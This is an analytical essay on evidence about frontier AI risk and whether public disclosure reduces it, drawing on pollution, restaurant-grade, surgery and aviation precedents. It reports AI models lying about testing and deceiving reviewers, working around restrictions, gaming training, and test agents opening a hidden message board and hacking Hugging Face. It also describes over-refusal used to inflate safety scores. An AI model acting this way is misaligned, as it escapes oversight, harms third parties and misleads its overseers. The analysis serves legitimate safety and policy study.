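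If sessions and conversations are the same unit, moderate alerts came to at most about one in 10,000. Anthropic reported a similarly low rate for its own internal use, although the two companies count different things. Both rates cover only what a monitor flags. OpenAI's monitor caught every case that employees had separately reported, which is reassuring about conspicuous misconduct but is not evidence about cases that both missed. Coding work inside an AI company is also a narrow sample of what people do with these models.

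In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed this, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The doubling is hard to use without the underlying rate, because it could mean 2% against 1% or 40% against 20%.

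The examples are more useful because some involve harm. One user waited hours for work that the model had promised to do in the background but could not. Another asked for a spreadsheet program in ambiguous terms, ran what the model supplied, and reported losing all their data. Other breaches were trivial, such as ending eight messages in a row with the same question. Sheahan also found that newer judges agreed more closely with human experts, catching more real problems with fewer false alarms. The count of breaches could therefore rise from one year to the next even if the models did not change.

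Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes examples from the company's own research and development work in which the model falsely claimed to have tested something end to end, and tried to avoid a second review by giving false information about its code. The card also reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal workings indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

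*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results on a public website although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. The harm was slight, though several participants in a public contest saw the results and used the method in their own entries before the company took the results down.

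OpenAI paused access, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. To test the changes, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is better evidence for a fix than most because the test cases came from real use, but OpenAI gives no counts and graded its own results.

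### Hacking ability

The same claims apply to dangerous capabilities, but the harm also depends on what people do. A model may be able to help with an attack that nobody ever asks it to help with, or one that a competent defender would stop.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical reasons for this restriction. One test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment.

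Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill. It came with general improvement in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models will gain it too. People without expertise could also use it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working one by the next morning.

Readers could check very little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws that the model had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents. A fingerprint is a short code that anyone can recompute from the full text. Readers have to trust Anthropic until it releases a document, when they can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company already had the document in April and has not changed it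 since.

The UK's AI Security Institute soon published its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but does not establish how well it would perform against good defences.

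*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which Anthropic's announcement had treated as one skill. The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes sceptics' claim that the two models were equally good partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

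The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. A group of 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The clearest example is curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

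The model's severity ratings also deserve some scepticism. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, covers a larger sample of 1,752 flaws in freely available software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% of them were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The samples may differ in ways other than size, but a reader relying on the April figure would have expected reviewers to confirm far more of the ratings.

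By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The flaws were in real, widely used software, so the capability goes well beyond a laboratory exercise. This does not show harm, because defenders were operating the model. The flaws need to be patched, and patching was slow. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had a patch. Many reports were only weeks old, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

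### Biological risk

Anthropic's system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic has often acted before it was sure. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier threshold of this kind, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

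Outsiders cannot easily repeat these judgements about what a model could do for someone, partly because of how Anthropic makes them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, says the verdict depends mostly on exercises in which people work with the model. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. A yes-or-no threshold also hides how close the decision was. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk although it judged that only CB-1 had been reached, and proposes intermediate warning levels for such borderline cases.

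The best public test of whether such help matters in practice is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

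Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better at growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a little or made no difference, and it probably did not triple the chance of success.

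The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had less statistical power than planned, with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

Even so, the result should lower confidence in benchmarks as a measure of danger. The models in the trial had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and reagents, errors an expert might have spotted. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not know what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

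One of the available models was Claude Opus 4, but the trial doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to apply stricter safeguards to it. The results didn't rule out an improvement of up to 2.6 times, and the harm from a mistake would be enormous. The trial also doesn't settle anything about Mythos 5, a much stronger model, or about CB-2, where the concern is a well-funded team with trained scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

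### Do staged tests exaggerate?

| Finding | Can researchers produce it? | Rate in real use | Harm | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in simulated companies | Yes, in several developers' models | Unknown | None shown | None established |
| Covert actions | Yes | Unknown | None shown | Strong in staged tests, weaker on realistic chats |
| Spread of learned cheating | Yes, with real training tasks | Unknown | None shown | Inoculation, with doubts about much stronger AI |
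| Misconduct by OpenAI's coding agents | Yes | At most about 1 moderate alert per 10,000 sessions | None reported | Monitor reviews work afterwards |
| Breaches in ChatGPT conversations | Yes | Occurs, overall rate unpublished | Lost time and data | None tested |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes | Occurred, rate unpublished | Slight | Better in a small replay |
| Mythos Preview's hacking | Yes | Defenders use it on real software | None shown | 75 of 530 reported flaws patched by May |
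| AI help for laboratory novices | Modest at most | Unknown | None shown | Not applicable |

The harm column is nearly empty, and its few entries concern spoiled spreadsheets and a leaked contest result. That is a fair starting point for the argument that staged tests exaggerate risk. Critics can argue that researchers looking for blackmail write a story in which blackmail is the obvious next move, and can keep adjusting it until the model produces it. A model trained on a vast amount of fiction may simply be continuing the story, but the headline then says that AI blackmails people. The laboratory trial supports a version of this complaint for capabilities, since models with impressive test scores made little difference to actual laboratory work.

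Defenders of these tests usually reply that they give early warning. If developers waited to measure a dangerous behaviour in real use, their first evidence of it would be the damage it did. In September 2025 OpenAI said that models then in use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm, but that it expected this to change as they took on longer and more consequential tasks. On this view, developers use staged scenarios to learn what to look for once the opportunity arises, and the percentages matter little. This is a reasonable defence of running the tests, though it gives less support for putting a dramatic percentage in the headline.

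Later events have borne out part of the warning. The June 2025 study found that models would do harmful things to reach their goals, and a year later OpenAI's long-running model pushed past restrictions to finish its tasks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing access and publishing the details, but calls the behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all" and doubts that better monitoring addresses its cause. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was more serious because it reached another company's systems. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accidentally rewarded credential-guessing, and the habit spread to related cheating. This is a milder parallel to the November 2025 finding, in which cheating led to general misconduct.

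Other parts of the warning have no such support so far. The published accounts of real use describe models that overstep to complete the work people gave them. None describes a model blackmailing someone to avoid replacement, and OpenAI's monitor raised no alert for coherent scheming in real work. The long-running model was also not covert in the sense used in the OpenAI and Apollo study. In one incident, it openly told its user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was working around a control.

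That incident also weakens the general charge of exaggeration. OpenAI had tested the model before letting staff use it, but the tests missed the behaviour because they were suited to models that work for shorter periods. They therefore understated a danger, unlike the tests that the novices' trial showed to be overstating one.

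## How disclosure can reduce risk, and what it has achieved in other industries

A test result reduces risk only if it leads somebody to act differently, and most of the evidence on when that happens comes from outside AI. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) studied American laws that make companies and public bodies publish facts about their products or practices. Such a law works when somebody reads and understands the information and changes a decision because of it, and the organisation then notices the change and responds by improving what it does. A safety standard is more direct, because the regulator tells the company what to change.

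Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent cheats in 8% of test runs. A bank's software team reads this and buys a different agent. The developer learns why it lost the sale and removes the faulty training exercises that taught the model to cheat.

Each step can fail. The software team may never open the document, or may not know whether 8% is high. The team may understand the figure but keep the agent anyway because they have spent six months building around it. The developer may wrongly assume that it lost a sale because of price. Or it may learn the real reason and train the model to pass that one test, which improves the published figure without making the agent more honest.

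Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure laws that change behaviour from those that achieve their purpose. Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses, but many shoppers used the labels to lose weight. A shopper who picks biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label without helping the law achieve its purpose. People mostly use new information when it is worth having, easy to understand and available when they make a decision, and many laws don't meet these conditions. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and called such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

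Companies sometimes respond to disclosure before anything is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, because they expected bad publicity. An AI developer that expects to publish a system card has a similar reason to fix an embarrassing fault before launch, though it also has a reason not to look for one.

### Six audiences for AI risk research

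Customers can switch to another model, or keep the same one and use it more carefully. Careful use is probably more realistic, because someone who reads that an agent sometimes deletes files can easily make backups and limit its access, whereas switching may mean rebuilding a product. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, also expect better-informed users to press developers to act more responsibly. But users have to read the information first, and several studies of American hospital report cards found that few patients knew about them or used them to choose a hospital. Patients continued to rely on their doctors, friends and families. Customers also have little reason to pay more for protection against a harm that would fall on strangers.

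Rival developers understand these findings better than almost anyone, and they can act on them without waiting for the publisher to respond. A company that reads about a new form of cheating by models can search its own training runs for it the same week. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could also use one another's reports to revise safety frameworks, plan for emergencies and screen customers. The main obstacle is that each company would rather read other companies' findings than share its own. The paper proposes sharing information only with developers that contribute it, and giving details of how a company trains its models to governments alone. The first rule gives companies a reason to take part, but it also withholds warnings from any developer that refuses, and that developer may well need them most.

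The chemical industry offers some precedent for reducing risk through disclosure. Since the 1980s, American employers have had to keep data sheets on hazardous substances for their workers. In one test, workers understood only about two-thirds of the information, and many had little power to change their conditions. The sheets were more useful to the companies that make and buy chemicals. In one survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer substances.

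Outside researchers can check a finding, repeat it and explain it to people who would never read the original. Epoch AI, for example, separated Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws from its skill at finding them. Environmental groups similarly turned pollution records into factory rankings that people could search by zip code. Researchers have less to examine when a finding concerns an unreleased model or depends on a company's private training process. They also have no power over the developer, so their work reduces risk only if one of the other audiences acts on it.

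Regulators are the only audience that can order a company to change, but they need legal authority and people who understand the evidence. Kolt and colleagues add that they also need the ability to keep sensitive information secure and the independence to act on it impartially. Governments have not always had this expertise. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, did not address general-purpose models. A published finding can help even a regulator that already has the right to demand information, because the regulator must first know there is something to ask about.

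Investors can sell their shares or demand safeguards before investing more. Insurers can charge more, refuse cover or require particular tests. But an investor can lose only what the investment is worth, even if a catastrophe costs the public far more. Insurers normally set prices from a record of past losses, and no such record exists for an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen. Investors and insurers are therefore likely to have the most influence over ordinary harms such as data breaches, which cause measurable financial losses and happen often enough to estimate.

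Publication can also inform the company's own staff. Most employees of a large company don't work on safety, and some will learn about a hazard from the published paper. Fung and colleagues note that environmental, safety and financial officers can use a disclosure requirement to win support for improvements they had previously failed to get. Similarly, a safety team that wants another month of testing has a better argument if the results will appear in public under the company's name. Employees can also complain or resign. But they may have careers and shares to protect, and they can act on a published finding only if someone allows its publication.

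### Toxic pollution

In 1984 a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory released into the air, water or land. The resulting public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, looked like a great success because reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. They fell 37% in the first five years but only 10% in the next five.

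Fung and colleagues found little sign that home buyers, job seekers or consumers used the data. Investors did react at first. In a study they cite, companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, and those whose pollution also got press coverage lost $6.2 million. In another study, 40 companies with heavy press coverage and large market reactions later cut releases by 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for comparable companies in their industries. The 40 companies may have cut more partly because they had the most pollution to cut. Officials and legislators also used the figures to enforce existing rules and write stricter ones.

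It is less certain how much pollution itself fell. The EPA, which runs the inventory, does not require factories to measure their releases for it, and those without suitable measurements may submit "reasonable estimates". Some companies reported lower figures after changing only how they made their estimates, and others replaced listed chemicals with substances that were not necessarily less toxic. Concentrations measured by government air monitors did not always fall as much as the reports implied. Factories that use less than a set amount of a chemical do not have to report it, so a plant that drops just below the limit disappears from the data while still polluting. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) used data from Massachusetts to study how such limits affect the conclusions people draw.

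Some of the evidence on accuracy is positive. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, report better data for lead, an important pollutant, and regard the improvement as a puzzle. It is hard to separate the effects of disclosure from those of other rules on the same factories. Bui compared petroleum refineries in states with different rules on toxic chemicals and concluded that publication may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not the only cause.

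Errors can also exaggerate danger. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, and the alarming data turned out to be wrong. Even accurate figures were easy to misread because they gave releases by weight. Newspapers used them to name the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to reduce the total weight they released, even though a few pounds of a very toxic chemical might matter more. Headline percentages from staged AI tests can mislead in a similar way.

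### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years, Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were the favourite example of disclosure that works. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from A to C, based on an official inspection. Inspectors had been giving scores for years, but restaurants had not displayed them in their windows.

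Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants with hospital data for all of California. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which suggested that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just more generous inspectors.

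Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as where display was compulsory. Grossman's theory of unravelling predicts this, since customers who know that inspectors hand out cards will be suspicious of a restaurant that doesn't display one. But Jin and Leslie warned that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory, as it soon did in most places.

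Nearly 30 other places, including New York City and South Korea, adopted grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to test their own grading system in Seattle, but admissions varied so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. They then investigated why the Los Angeles result had been so clear.

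The original hospital data began in 1995. Longer records showed that a severe salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before that, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its cards. Neighbouring Orange County never graded its restaurants in this period:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
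|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards in 1998. The estimated fall in hospital admissions there was about a quarter, similar to the estimate for Los Angeles. Because the method produces a similar result for places that never adopted the cards, it cannot show that the cards worked in Los Angeles.

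Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stand by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. But they accept that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters if a regional outbreak caused the drop.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so it is still reasonable to think that diners noticed the cards and that restaurants responded. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a more recent study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco, supports the idea that diners notice scores. It found that posting the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones, and that a prominent warning on the worst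 restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. But grades can become unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil helped to found, reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

So even for restaurant grades, the textbook case, the evidence is good for the early steps in the chain but weak for the last one, better health. Fung and colleagues had ranked restaurant grades as one of only three highly effective systems out of eight, partly because of the hospital result.

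### Heart surgery report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each patient was, to avoid penalising surgeons who took hard cases. Patients could in principle choose the best surgeon, and every surgeon had a reason to improve.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this with records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They studied everyone who had bypass surgery and everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. The second group matters because surgeons can turn down risky bypass patients, which changes who is in the first group but not the second.

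Bypass patients in the two states were healthier after publication. Their earlier hospital use, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but the extra operations all went to the healthier patients.

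Patients who had been in hospital the year before their heart attack did worse. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found that deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points, though the other found no significant change. Healthier patients gained slightly, and hospital spending rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for the operation.

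The cards made sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. They may also have led surgeons to improve over a longer period than the data covered. But the adjustment for illness could use only what the state recorded, and a surgeon examining a patient knows more than that. Earlier studies of New York had reported dramatic improvements because they counted deaths only among patients who had the operation, and so missed those surgeons turned away.

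Frontier developers have similar ways to improve their published results. They can leave out tests that their models are likely to fail. If outsiders judge a company by how rarely its model gives dangerous answers, the company can make the model refuse anything that sounds risky, including legitimate questions from doctors and security engineers. The score would improve, and it would not reflect the legitimate questions refused.

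### Aviation reports without names

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names of people and companies before it publishes anything. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly and there was no accident. Airlines, aircraft makers and officials can use the reports to change a checklist or a confusing runway sign. The system doesn't depend on public pressure, since passengers cannot use the reports to avoid a careless airline.

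Nobody can reliably estimate how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. But it does collect information that public scoring would discourage people from giving. Kolt and colleagues cite aviation as a model for a stronger safety culture in AI. They note that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports of harm in 2024, did not track near misses.

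Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights take off every day, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of an incident may reveal which company was involved. The reports' readers would mostly be those same companies, so an anonymous reporting system could spread warnings and fixes but would put little pressure on a developer that ignored them.

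### The conditions for success

Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, set out six conditions for disclosure to work. People must lack information that disclosure can provide, the problem must be measurable, and the facts must be simple enough to communicate. Readers must be willing and able to make better choices, and the company must be able to improve. It must also be acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. They add that even a well-designed law needs penalties and enforcement, because companies have many reasons to minimise or distort bad news.

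Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Measurement is a much bigger problem. Diners can compare restaurants by their letter grades, but there is no agreed scale for misalignment or for help with weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are its own thresholds, and the cheating rates that METR and Gray Swan publish come from different tasks. Gray Swan's tracker is perhaps the closest thing to a restaurant grade, because it runs the same tests on models from several companies, but it covers only a narrow set of hazards.

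A standard measure can also lead companies to optimise for a good score. Leslie cautioned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only during official tests. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model that recognises a test can have the same effect without anyone at the company intending it.

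Disclosure schemes differ in whether anyone independent checks the information. A county inspector gave restaurants their grades, whereas factories estimated their own pollution and nobody audited the estimates systematically. Listed companies must have outside auditors, and the American securities regulator can punish false accounts. These safeguards did not prevent the Enron scandal of 2001, in which a large energy company hid its debts and its auditors failed to report the fraud. Frontier AI is closer to the pollution case, because developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves and outsiders check only some of them.

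The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its accuracy. The restaurant card works because people see it at the door, while they can still eat somewhere else. A 1988 American law requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure, which is usually too late to save the plant and leaves little time to find another job. Fung and colleagues rated the law ineffective. AI research is often published late too. A paper may take months, and a system card normally comes too late to warn anyone about internal deployment. Rival developers and regulators can react faster than most customers if the developer tells them before launch.

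Some hazards are easier for a developer to remove than others. Anthropic could find and remove training exercises that rewarded guessing credentials. Hacking ability is harder to remove because, in Mythos Preview, it came with general skill at coding and reasoning, which customers want. Public pressure can persuade a company to limit who uses such a model or to monitor it more closely, but it is unlikely to persuade the company to make the model worse at programming.

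### Rare catastrophes

Disclosure works best when readers can learn from experience. If people keep falling ill after eating at restaurants with a C hygiene grade, diners learn to take the grades seriously, and inspectors learn which faults matter. An AI catastrophe might never happen, or might happen only once, so people can't learn from repeated cases in the same way.

Suppose a careful AI developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 1% chance, ten times as high. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% for the careful developer and 95.1% for the careless one. Someone who first thought a company equally likely to be either kind, then saw it go five years without a catastrophe, should still put the chance that it is careless at about 49%. Customers, investors and insurers who judge developers by their track records would therefore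 treat the two almost alike.

Fung and colleagues cite research showing that most people overestimate the risk of rare, dramatic events but find it particularly hard to connect low probabilities with everyday decisions such as what to buy. An alarming paper about AI and pandemics may therefore frighten many readers without changing which model they use. If more warnings follow and no disaster occurs, they may decide that the first warning was wrong.

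Disclosure requirements have often followed disasters. Congress required financial reports after the stock market crash of 1929, and pollution reports after the Bhopal gas leak. If AI follows the same pattern, even the best-designed reporting system will come only after a disaster it might have prevented.

Near misses can partly substitute for accidents as a source of lessons, as they do in aviation. When OpenAI's long-running model worked around a restriction and published contest results, the harm was slight, but the company learned something about how a more capable model might escape its controls. Other developers can learn from accounts of small failures like this without a catastrophe. Near misses are less useful for biological weapons, because there may be no minor incidents before a serious one. Evidence about that risk has to come from evaluations and laboratory trials, which take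 expertise to interpret, so regulators, rival developers and the company's own staff are more promising audiences than the general public.

Relying on disclosure also requires that it be acceptable for results to differ from person to person. A diner who ignores a restaurant's bad grade is the one who gets sick. But choosing the most careful AI developer does not protect a customer from a pathogen that someone made with another company's model. Fung and colleagues describe a similar choice over leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels showing lead content and let drivers decide. It banned leaded petrol instead, because lead can damage children's brains and legislators would not accept some communities continuing to breathe more of it than others.

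## Disclosure and internal controls: OpenAI's incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had already published research on agents that overstepped their limits. Weeks before the break-in, some of its staff had seen agents message each other through a channel nobody had given them and reach the internet without permission. Because OpenAI later published a detailed chronology, the incident is a good test of whether publishing research on a hazard leads anyone to control it.

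### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Of the two models that took part, an unnamed research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working in groups, and never intended to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers but ran with reduced safeguards in the test. OpenAI ran the test in environments without direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

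Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside an OpenAI service for distributing software. METR (2026), in its investigation with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated this way, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Stuck agents looked for answers online and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

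Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported "tens of thousands of automated actions" in its first public statement, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

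Cheating by breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

One agent looked at the message board, described what it saw as "clearly unethical" and left without joining in. A developer that examined just a few runs might therefore have seen only well-behaved agents.

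### What OpenAI knew, published and controlled

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the post that accompanied it.

| Date (2026) | Known inside OpenAI | Published | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the message board during a hacking test | Nothing | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
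| 5–6 July | After agents' activity crashes the internal service, staff open a security incident and find that agents had gained administrator access | Nothing public; OpenAI tells the software's maker about the flaw | OpenAI rebuilds the service and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7–8 July | Leaders handling the incident do not know what the message board meant | Nothing | Tests resume on 7 July; agents reach the internet again on 8 July |
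| 11–13 July | OpenAI has not noticed the attack | Nothing | Nothing stops the agents |
| 16 July | OpenAI does not know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face replaces stolen credentials |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Nothing public; OpenAI tells Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the tests |
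| 21 July | OpenAI is still investigating | OpenAI discloses its role | By 25 July it has stopped all training and use of the main model |
| 26 August | OpenAI has reconstructed the events | OpenAI's full report | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring, partly in place |

For seven weeks after the first sighting, neither company published anything about these agents. That silence is hard to blame for the attack, because the people who most needed the information worked at OpenAI. One team there had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how important it was. They treated the compromised service as an ordinary security problem, repaired it and let the tests resume. An internal email would have reached them, and a public notice in June might have.

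The public disclosure did not prompt OpenAI to stop the tests either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI stopped the tests only after its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The disclosure did help when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, because they knew whom to ask. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. Without the disclosure, the two companies might have gone on investigating the same attack separately.

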